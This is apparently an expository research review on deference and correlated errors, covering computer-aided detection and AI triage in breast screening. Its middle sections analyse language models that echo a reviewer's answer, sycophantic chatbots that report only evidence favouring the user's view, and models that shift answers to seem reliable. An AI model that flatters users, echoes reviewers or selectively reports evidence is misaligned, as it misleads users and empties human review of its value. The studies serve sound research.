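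Using averages in the equation can also give the wrong error rate. In this example, CAD fails on 10.4% of cancers in practice and t averages 0.086. With those two averages, the equation predicts that readers will miss 17.5% of cancers, which is too low. CAD fails most often on the cancers where its failure does the most harm, so the calculation needs another covariance term.

### How much of the coherence index is deference

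A high t can result from deference, but it can also arise when reader and machine find the same cancers hard. In the example, t is 0.31 for the two classes combined, although it is only 0.04 for nine cancers in ten. Strigini and colleagues warned that a class of apparently similar cancers could contain such a mixture, and that readers might be ignoring CAD altogether within each part of it.

The 2004 experiments by Alberdi and colleagues provide a check, because a second group read the same cancers without CAD. Readers with CAD missed 19% of the cancers that it had marked correctly and about 61% of those it had not, so t was about 0.42. Readers without CAD missed 10% of the first set of cancers and about 43% of the second, a difference of about 0.33, so most of t reflects cancers that were hard for both readers and CAD. Leaving out the six cancers that were probably invisible reduces the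 two differences to about 0.34 and 0.28.

The same calculation is possible for two studies in which each reader worked both with and without CAD: the original UK trial and the American test by Taplin and colleagues.

| Study | t with CAD | Same gap without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 experiments | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| UK trial | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Taplin and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

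The differences are small and consistent, but they do not fully measure the harm. In the 2004 experiments, readers with CAD missed 18 percentage points more of the cancers that CAD had failed to mark than readers without it did. They also missed nine points more of the cancers it had marked correctly, and subtracting this from the 18 gives the 0.09. The subtraction makes sense if the nine points reflect a general difference between the two groups of readers, but it leaves out part of CAD's effect if CAD caused them.

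In the study by Shi and colleagues, help from a language model was associated with a much larger change. In one condition, Sonnet offered raters up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. On questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. These figures imply that t was about 0.63 with help and 0.40 without.

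The comparison is observational, because the records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random. It also may not reflect trust in the model. Raters saw the answers in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred. Yet when the preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters seldom picked the right one. In a set of questions about detecting lies, they picked it in 11% of the responses in which they chose a listed answer. The model's wrong answers may have looked plausible, or come with more persuasive rationales.

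### If the model has seen the reviewer's answer

The CAD equation does not cover cases where a language model makes a mistake because it has read the reviewer's mistake. The following example uses invented numbers to extend the calculation to those cases.

A reviewer and a model each answer a series of yes-or-no cases, and each is wrong 20% of the time. At first their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Only the reviewer is wrong on another 16%, and only the model is wrong on the remaining 16%.

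When they agree, the reviewer keeps the answer. When they disagree, the reviewer switches to the model's answer 60% of the time if the model is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The reviewer's final error has three parts:

4% + (16% × 0.4) + (16% × 0.2) = 13.6%

The combined error rate has three parts: cases that both the reviewer and the model got wrong, right corrections that the reviewer rejected, and wrong corrections that the reviewer accepted. Consulting the model cut the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 13.6%.

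Now suppose the model repeats the reviewer's answer on a random half of the cases and answers independently on the rest. The reviewer's error stays at 20% on the first half and is 13.6% on the second, so it averages 16.8%. Agreement rises to 84%.

| | Model never echoes | Echoes half the time | Always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between first answers | 68% | 84% | 100% |
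| Reviewer's final error | 13.6% | 16.8% | 20% |
| Coherence index t | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The model is right 80% of the time in every column, because the reviewer it copies is also right 80% of the time. An accuracy test would therefore miss the problem if the model could see the reviewer's answers during the test. Comparing the model's answers with and without the reviewer's opinion in its input would reveal the copying.

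The lower limit from the CAD model is also no longer meaningful here. P(Hf|Ms) falls from 8% to 4% when the model starts echoing, even though the reviewer's final error rises. It falls because an echoing model is more often right on cases that the reviewer had already got right. The drop therefore doesn't show that a more accurate model could bring the reviewer's error down to 4%.

### When echoing does no harm

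Echoing removes disagreements, so it does harm only if disagreements help the reviewer on balance. Write r for the reviewer's error rate and m for the model's. Let a be the share of right corrections that the reviewer accepts and b the share of wrong ones. An independent model improves the reviewer's answers if

r × (1 − m) × a > (1 − r) × m × b

The left side is the errors the model corrects, and the right side is the errors it introduces. If the reviewer and the model are equally accurate, echoing does harm whenever the reviewer accepts right corrections more readily than wrong ones.

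A much more accurate reviewer does not need the model. Suppose the reviewer errs 5% of the time and the model 20%, with the same acceptance rates as before. Consulting an independent model raises the reviewer's error rate to 6.4%. The rate rises to 5.7% with a model that echoes half the time and stays at 5% with one that always echoes.

But echoing can still do harm when the reviewer is somewhat better than the model. A reviewer who errs 10% of the time would err 8.8% of the time with the same independent model, but 10% of the time if the model always echoed the reviewer. The model would look better, because its own accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%.

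*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* uses Bayes' rule to judge how much a model should defer to a user, given the model's initial confidence and how informative the user is. By that standard, a model that is right 80% of the time should usually adopt the answer of a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. Doing so makes the model's answer more accurate, but the reviewer can then learn nothing from it.

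For simplicity, the example assumes that the model echoes right and wrong answers equally often. A model that echoed mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do less damage. The example also assumes that the reviewer's acceptance rates stay the same, but a reviewer who rarely meets disagreement might take it more seriously, or might come to trust the model too much. If the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the model, a model that answers independently helps less, so echoing does less harm.

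### What agreement is worth as evidence

When the reviewer and the model agree, how far their answer can be trusted depends on how often the model copies the reviewer. If it never does, they agree on 68% of cases and are both right on 64%, so an agreed answer is right 94% of the time. If the model copies half the time, this falls to 86%. If it always copies, it falls to 80%, the same as for the reviewer alone. With more than two possible answers, independent mistakes would often differ, so agreement between independent judges would be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

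Copying matters even more when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI copied the doctor on a random half of patients, the chance after two flags would be only about 11%, because most double flags would be the doctor's false alarms repeated.

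People who do not realise that two opinions share a source will count the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a quantity from a common pool of facts, and λ is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates as if they were independent. If λ is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse. It begins to help only when its precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) exceeds

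(2λ − 1) × (τ₀ + τ_H)

where τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start and τ_H that of the person's own information.

The harm from double-counting can be small. If τ₀ and τ_H are equal and the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's facts, double-counting raises the expected squared error by at most about 2% over working alone. If the person already knows all of them, the maximum increase is 12.5%. The AI in this model never sees the person's estimate, but an AI that repeated that estimate would add to the overlap in their information.

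### Careful reasoners and agreeable chatbots

A user who knew that a chatbot was echoing them could try to correct for it. Batista and Griffiths proved that a perfectly rational user learns nothing from a sycophantic chatbot, but their proof assumes that the user is unaware of the bias. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption.

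A simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. Each piece has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, making it up if necessary. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial becomes 99% sure of the false claim once reports supporting it outnumber reports against it by 12.

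This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in about half of the conversations in which the chatbot was always sycophantic, and the rate was measurably higher than normal even when only one response in ten was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report.

Warning the user helped more. A user who knew the chatbot could be sycophantic, and had to estimate how often it was, was much less likely to become sure of the false claim. The risk stayed above normal when 10–50% of responses were sycophantic, and fell when the share was higher because the user could then detect the pattern. A chatbot that reported only true evidence misled these users more than one that invented evidence, perhaps because selective truths are harder to detect. The simulated user could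 learn only from the chatbot, so the setting was harsher than most reviewers' work.

The effect of double-counting can also build up across many users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), people repeatedly measure some quantity and consult an AI that learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the AI's view as independent, although it already contains their own. Let u be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and v the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth if

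number of people × u × v > 1

With 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. A single reviewer and a model would cross it only if at least one of them gave the other's view more weight than its own. The proof assumes that the AI knows only what people tell it. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and independent sources of AI ability could move a real group back towards the truth.

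*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much users and chatbots influence each other, using chat logs from 19 people, most of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Another language model labelled which of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. But this shows only that delusional messages from one side help to predict those from the other, and the participants were far from typical users.

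How people check a model's answers may encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a model whose objective is to appear reliable to a user who checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. The model can then do best by moving its answers towards what the user expects, even though nothing rewards agreement directly. The same objective can also push answers away from the user's expectations. A reliable model risks less by giving answers far from what the user expected, so bold answers are a sign of reliability, and an unreliable model may exaggerate its answers to appear reliable.

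Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Compared with having no chatbot, consulting it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

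A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but still did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they are misled only when there is more than usual. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. In the puzzle Batista and Griffiths used, the chatbot could offer little except examples, whereas here it could supply facts and arguments that people had overlooked.

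The yes-or-no example above can produce the same result. A reviewer whose model echoes them half the time errs on 16.8% of cases, compared with 20% for a reviewer working alone and the 13.6% possible with an independent model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice and with even more sycophantic advice, so their experiment does not show how much better people would have done if the chatbot had not known which way they were leaning.

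## Second readers in breast screening and the attempt to replace them with computer marks

Routine breast screening provides evidence on how often one person's judgment simply follows another's. Some clinics that use double reading show the second reader the first reader's decision, while others hide it. In the 2000s, British researchers tried replacing the second reader with computer-aided detection (CAD). American clinics mostly used one reader and added CAD to assist that reader.

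### What a second reader adds

Much of the English evidence comes from CO-OPS, a trial that covered almost 1.2 million women between 2012 and 2014. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used its records on 805,206 women from 33 screening centres. The first reader chose to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers chose to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut this to 4.08%, so the centres recalled fewer women than the first readers would have alone. They also found more cancers, because second readers picked out 627 that first readers had missed, 8.9% of the total of 7,055.

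A second opinion can have both effects because readers disagree mostly about healthy women. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women from the same trial whose second reader had not seen the first reader's decision. The table combines the paper's counts for first and later screening visits. Women count as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it at that screening, at the next one or between the two.

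| Readers' decisions | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose recall | 3,251 | 9,416 |
| Only one chose recall | 680 | 13,582 |
| Neither chose recall | 2,925 | 371,828 |

About one woman in four had cancer when both readers wanted to recall her, compared with about one in 21 when only one reader did. Arbitrators can therefore dismiss most disagreements and usually be right. But if they had dismissed all of them, they would have sent home 680 women with cancer, 17% of the cancers that at least one reader had flagged. Many of the 2,925 cancers that neither reader flagged were probably too small to see, since some were found only three years later.

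Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) report in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that 13 of the 46 centres in CO-OPS used a single third reader for arbitration and 33 used a discussion among two or more readers. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) warn in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that an arbitration panel may dismiss abnormalities that later prove to be cancer.

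*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch screening region. When two readers there disagree about a woman, she is recalled without arbitration. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancers being found and also to more false alarms. The first readers found one cancer for about every five women they recalled, compared with one for every seven or eight of the second readers' additional recalls.

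These studies cannot show exactly what one reader would do alone because, as Coolen and colleagues point out, radiologists might read differently if they knew that nobody would check after them. Counting the extra cancers may also overstate the benefit of finding them. In the English records, the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm. More of the second reader's finds were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cancers of this kind would never harm the woman, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

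### Hiding the first reader's decision

The best comparison of blinded and unblinded reading comes from the same Dutch region. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues report in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* that the region alternated between the two procedures every month between 2009 and 2011. Second readers read 44,491 mammograms without access to the first reader's decision and 42,996 with access to it. Any disagreement led to a recall.

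*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that sensitivity was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without it. Interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women with blinding. Screening found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 6.5 without, although this difference could be due to chance. However, blinding also raised recalls from 2.9% to 3.3% and led to more biopsies. Ultrasound-guided needle biopsies, for example, rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women.

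One reader's vote was enough for a recall, so the second reader could change the outcome only for a woman the first had passed. The lower sensitivity without blinding therefore suggests that second readers became less willing to recall a woman once they saw that a colleague had passed her. They also seem to have gone along with more of their colleagues' recalls, since the two readers had disagreed about 57% of the women recalled with blinding but only 29% of those recalled without it.

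The Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to settle each disagreement in a slightly smaller set of 84,927 mammograms, to estimate the effect arbitration would have had.

| Procedure | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, every disagreement recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blinded, third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Not blinded, every disagreement recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
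| Not blinded, third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Arbitration would have cancelled the whole gain in sensitivity from blinding, but blinded reading with arbitration would have recalled about a fifth fewer women than unblinded reading without arbitration. A programme with independent readers can choose between finding more cancers and recalling fewer healthy women. The third radiologist knew that no woman's care depended on these decisions, so arbitration in a working clinic might turn out differently.

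Cooper and colleagues studied clinics that did arbitrate, using CO-OPS records on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34% of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's opinion, which the screening software replaced with the word "Entered". When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, a blinded second reader had a 69.8% chance of agreeing, and an unblinded one had a 74.7% chance. If the first reader had passed her, the second reader's chance of recalling her was 2.3% either way.

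English second readers thus appear to have followed colleagues who flagged a mammogram but not colleagues who passed one, whereas Dutch second readers followed both. One possible reason is that when a second reader flagged a mammogram that a colleague had passed, in the Netherlands that decision alone sent the woman to hospital, while in England it only sent her case to arbitration. Radiologists have long known that one reader can sway the next. Cooper and colleagues trace the term "alliterative error", for a mistake that one reader picks up from another, to a 1967 monograph by Smith.

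In England, when both readers recall a woman, her case usually skips arbitration, so a second reader who copies a false alarm removes the step most likely to correct it. Blinding had a small overall effect. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinding and 4.16% without. Among the recalled women, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the unblinded group. Sensitivity was about 82.5% in both groups.

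Blinding may not explain all of that difference, because nobody assigned it at random and most centres used only one procedure. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to see. The blinded centres may have had more experienced staff. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls within the six centres that used both procedures. The evidence that second readers copied their colleagues is stronger than the evidence about overall recalls. If second readers at blinded centres were just less inclined to recall anyone, they should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they did not.

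CO-OPS itself tested a different way of making two readers' mistakes less alike. Readers work through mammograms in batches of about 35, and psychologists have often found that people miss more as they go on searching. If both readers tire at the same point, they may miss the same cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore had the second reader work through randomly chosen batches in the opposite order. This made no difference to detection, with readers finding cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The results were much the same in the 16 centres that blinded the second reader.

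Readers' attention did not decline as expected. Over 40 mammograms, a reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but the cancer detection rate stayed the same. If tiredness was not causing the readers' lapses, reversing the reading order could not make them fall on different mammograms.

It is easy to hide the first reader's decision from the second, but many centres did not do it. European guidelines used to recommend this blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not require it of the centres in their trial because they thought restricting access to a woman's records could put her at risk.

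### One reader with CAD in place of two readers

Having two skilled readers check every mammogram costs more than having one, and many countries are short of readers. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a large test of CAD as a substitute for the second reader. In the trial, CADET II, a team led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Almost all the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two procedures on the same women.

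In this main group, the two procedures together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 of them and a single reader with CAD found 198. Double readers recalled 3.4% of women and single readers with CAD recalled 3.9%, or about five more women in every 1,000.

Double reading and a reader with CAD both found 170 of the cancers. Double reading found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a report on a follow-up study, also describes each procedure catching cancers the other missed. Any two sets of readers would differ on some cancers, so this does not show that CAD contributes something special.

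Double reading had an advantage in the comparison of recall rates. According to NEJM Clinician, a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements between the two human readers, whereas the reader with CAD worked without a second reader. In AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), Gilbert recommended using arbitration with CAD as well, to keep recalls low.

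A second reader can force another review of a case, whereas a CAD mark can only draw the reader's attention to a possible cancer. If a blinded second reader wants to recall a woman whom the first reader has passed, someone else must look at the case. If CAD marks a cancer and the reader dismisses the mark, the woman is not recalled and nobody looks at the case again.

The readers were also unusually skilled. According to the systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, they all had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. The review rated the trial's quality as moderate and cautioned that less experienced readers might not do as well.

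### Why CADET II did not show the harm found in the laboratory

In the London experiments, readers did worse with CAD on cancers it had failed to mark. CADET II did not test for this effect, although its results seem more reassuring. It compared one reader using CAD with two readers, never with the same reader without CAD. A reader who missed a few cancers because CAD had not marked them, and found as many others because it had, would have done as well in the trial as a reader unaffected by CAD.

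CAD also misses far fewer cancers in a clinic than it did in those test sets. Readers in the 2004 London study failed to recall 18 percentage points more of the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers when they had CAD. Suppose the same harm occurred in CADET II, and that CAD missed 10% of the cancers there. Overall sensitivity would fall by 1.8 points:

10% × 18 points = 1.8 points

That is about four of the 227 cancers. According to the systematic review, the true difference in sensitivity between the two procedures could have been up to about seven points in either direction. Even if the trial had included readers without CAD, it would have been too small to detect a loss of four cancers.

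The researchers also could not count many of the cancers that both procedures missed, because they did not yet have full data on cancers that appeared after screening. True sensitivity was therefore lower than the published figures of about 87%. The omission does not bias the comparison between the two procedures, but it excludes some of the cancers on which a missing mark might have mattered.

The rarity of cancer in real screening does not explain the difference, and may make deference worse. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In Kunar's own earlier work, people without medical training learned to search mammograms for rare cancers, and missed many more of them when the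 CAD mark was absent or in the wrong place. Other experiments found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare. Novices may depend on marks more than radiologists do, but test sets with a high proportion of cancers could still understate the effect of each missing mark, even though they exaggerate how many marks are missing.

### CAD in ordinary American practice

American clinics usually kept their single reader when they bought CAD, so their records can show whether CAD improved that reader's work. According to Kunar, US rules require the reader to look at the images first without CAD.

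In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. At those facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

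The study caused a dispute. The seven facilities were a small sample, their radiologists were new to CAD, and other changes there could have affected the results. The following year, Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* presented a new study as a rebuttal. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008), the new study covered nearly a quarter of a million mammograms and found that one reader with CAD was more sensitive than two readers and recalled fewer women. But the recall rate was still higher than for one reader without CAD. The systematic review rated the new study's quality as low.

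Fenton and colleagues answered some of the objections in 2011 with *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which covered more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities. Twenty-five of the facilities had adopted CAD and used it for more than two years on average, so inexperience was a less likely explanation for the harm to specificity. That harm was smaller but still clear, with the odds of correctly passing a healthy woman 13% lower when facilities used CAD. Sensitivity did not clearly change, and the invasive cancers that CAD users found were no smaller or less advanced.

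Both studies used film mammograms, which clinics were replacing with digital ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), by Constance Lehman and colleagues, compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
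| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The extra false alarms had disappeared, but CAD still brought no benefit. Because the radiologists who used CAD may have been less skilled than those who did not, Lehman and colleagues also compared readings with and without CAD by the same radiologists. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. That would reduce a radiologist's sensitivity from 87% to about 78%, for example.

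This comparison removes lasting differences in skill between radiologists, but the patients and equipment may still have differed, because the same person may have used CAD at one clinic and not at another, or only in later years. The true loss of sensitivity could also be anywhere from less than one percentage point to about 20. A loss would be expected if the absence of a mark reassured radiologists, but the comparison does not show that CAD had failed to mark the cancers they missed.

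The American results do not contradict CADET II, which inferred that CAD could help a single reader find more cancers. Two readers usually find 4–14% more cancers than one, and in CADET II one reader with CAD matched two. The American studies compared single readers with and without CAD directly and found no clear gain. American radiologists also recalled far more healthy women than the British readers did, about 8.5% compared with 3% in CADET II. Readers who recall so many women may leave fewer visible cancers for CAD to point out.

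### Why nearly every mark is false

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used a CAD system that placed an average of 2.5 false marks on each mammogram. In a group of 1,000 screened women, nine of them with cancer, that rate would produce 2,500 false marks. Even if CAD marked every cancer on both images of the breast, there would be only 18 true marks, so more than 99% of all marks would be false.

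A reader in England must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that minimum, a reader using this software would see about 12,500 false marks and about 45 women with a cancer that screening could find. CAD had marked 64% of the healthy women's mammograms, so the reader could not recall every woman with a mark and would have to dismiss most marks.

The same study shows roughly how much more a reader can learn from the absence of marks than from a mark. CAD correctly marked 80 of the study's 85 screen-detected cancers. If these rates applied to 1,000 women, nine of whom had cancer, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

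| | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 8.5 | 639 | 1.3% |
| No marks | 0.5 | 352 | 0.15% |

The chance of cancer is 0.9% before the reader looks at the computer's marks. It rises only to 1.3% if there is a mark, but falls to about 0.15% if there are none.

But CAD did so well on these 85 cancers partly because they were the ones human readers had already found. The study also included 230 cancers that were found later, and CAD had marked the right place on the earlier mammograms for only 39 of them, or 17%. Many of the others were probably not yet visible. Even so, an unmarked mammogram is much weaker reassurance about the cancers that readers tend to overlook, which CAD was supposed to help them find.

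### Whether readers ignored the marks

One might expect readers who see thousands of false marks to start ignoring them. Gilbert and colleagues looked for a connection between marks and recalls in 315 women with cancer and 861 healthy women. The eight readers had trained for two months on sets in which cancers became steadily rarer, to get used to dismissing marks. One reader examined each mammogram alone, then looked at the marks and decided whether to recall the woman.

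| Mammogram | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| Healthy, no marks | 5 of 306 (2%) |
| Healthy, at least one mark | 40 of 555 (7%) |
| Cancer, no marks | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 21 of 85 (25%) |
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 97 of 119 (82%) |

The software drew larger marks on areas it rated more suspicious. Among healthy women with a mark for a possible lump, readers recalled 5% when the largest mark was small and 10% when it was large. When CAD had correctly marked a cancerous lump, they recalled 71% of women with small marks and 94% of those with large ones. Mark size made no clear difference to recall for cancers that showed up only as calcifications (tiny specks of calcium).

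These figures do not prove that the marks changed any reader's decision. The software often marks shadows that a radiologist would also find suspicious, so readers might have recalled many of the same women without CAD. Readers also recalled 29 women whose cancers had no correct mark, which Gilbert and colleagues saw as a sign that missing marks had not misled readers. But in 21 of those 29 cases CAD had marked a harmless area, so some of the women may have been recalled because of a false mark. Readers did not recall another 164 women whose cancers had no correct mark, and without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many of them the same readers would have recalled without CAD.

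The Italian test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, provides stronger evidence that marks change decisions. The same radiologists read mammograms with and without CAD, which marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used it, by 5% to 94%. If they had learned to ignore the marks, some should have recalled fewer.

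## Screening trials that gave AI different places in the reading order

Since 2021, European researchers have tested newer AI systems in routine breast screening that rate how likely a whole mammogram is to show cancer and also mark suspicious areas. A screening programme can therefore use them to decide which mammograms need a second reader, or count the AI as one of the readers. The four largest projects differ in how much radiologists know about the AI's result when they make their first decision about a mammogram.

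| Trial | Randomised? | What the radiologist knows of the AI's result at first reading |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Yes | The risk score from the start, and marks on suspicious areas at the end |
| PRAIM, Germany | No | Whether the AI labelled the mammogram normal, then a warning if the radiologist passes one that the AI rated highly suspicious |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | No | Nothing |
| EDITH, UK, AI after the reader | Yes | Nothing until the radiologist has read the mammogram |
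| EDITH, UK, AI before the reader | Yes | Whether the AI rated the likelihood of cancer high or low |

### MASAI: a risk score before the reading

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their reading.

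Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later added the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
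| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The trial still passed its main test, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

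The rise in sensitivity partly reflects earlier diagnosis. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but screening found 76 more in the AI group, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them, and both kinds of cancer raise the measured sensitivity. Each group had three low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ, the kind least likely to cause harm, which is somewhat reassuring.

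Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score to influence their judgment, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Readers should raise fewer false alarms when they know a mammogram is low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they know it is high-risk. This works on average if the scores are accurate, but a low score on a mammogram with a cancer makes the reader more likely to pass it. That mammogram also has only one reader, so no colleague can catch the mistake.

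Readers did not always follow the AI. They were supposed to recall women in its highest-risk category unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI placed 655 women in that category, but only 38.9% were recalled. This recall rate does not show how readers responded to falsely low scores, however, and in most of the laboratory experiments missing marks did more harm than false ones.

Screening with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. No other major type was found less often with AI. The AI may have contributed to the difference by giving some of these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not find that it tended to do so, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

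MASAI cannot separate deference from the AI's accuracy because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most of its mammograms had one reader instead of two, and that reader knew the score and could see any marks. Readers could therefore have missed a cancer because the score was reassuring, because there was no second reader, or because the cancer was not visible. The researchers also did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so they could not check how often unaided readers found cancers that the AI would have scored as low-risk. Running the same software on the stored images could provide that comparison.

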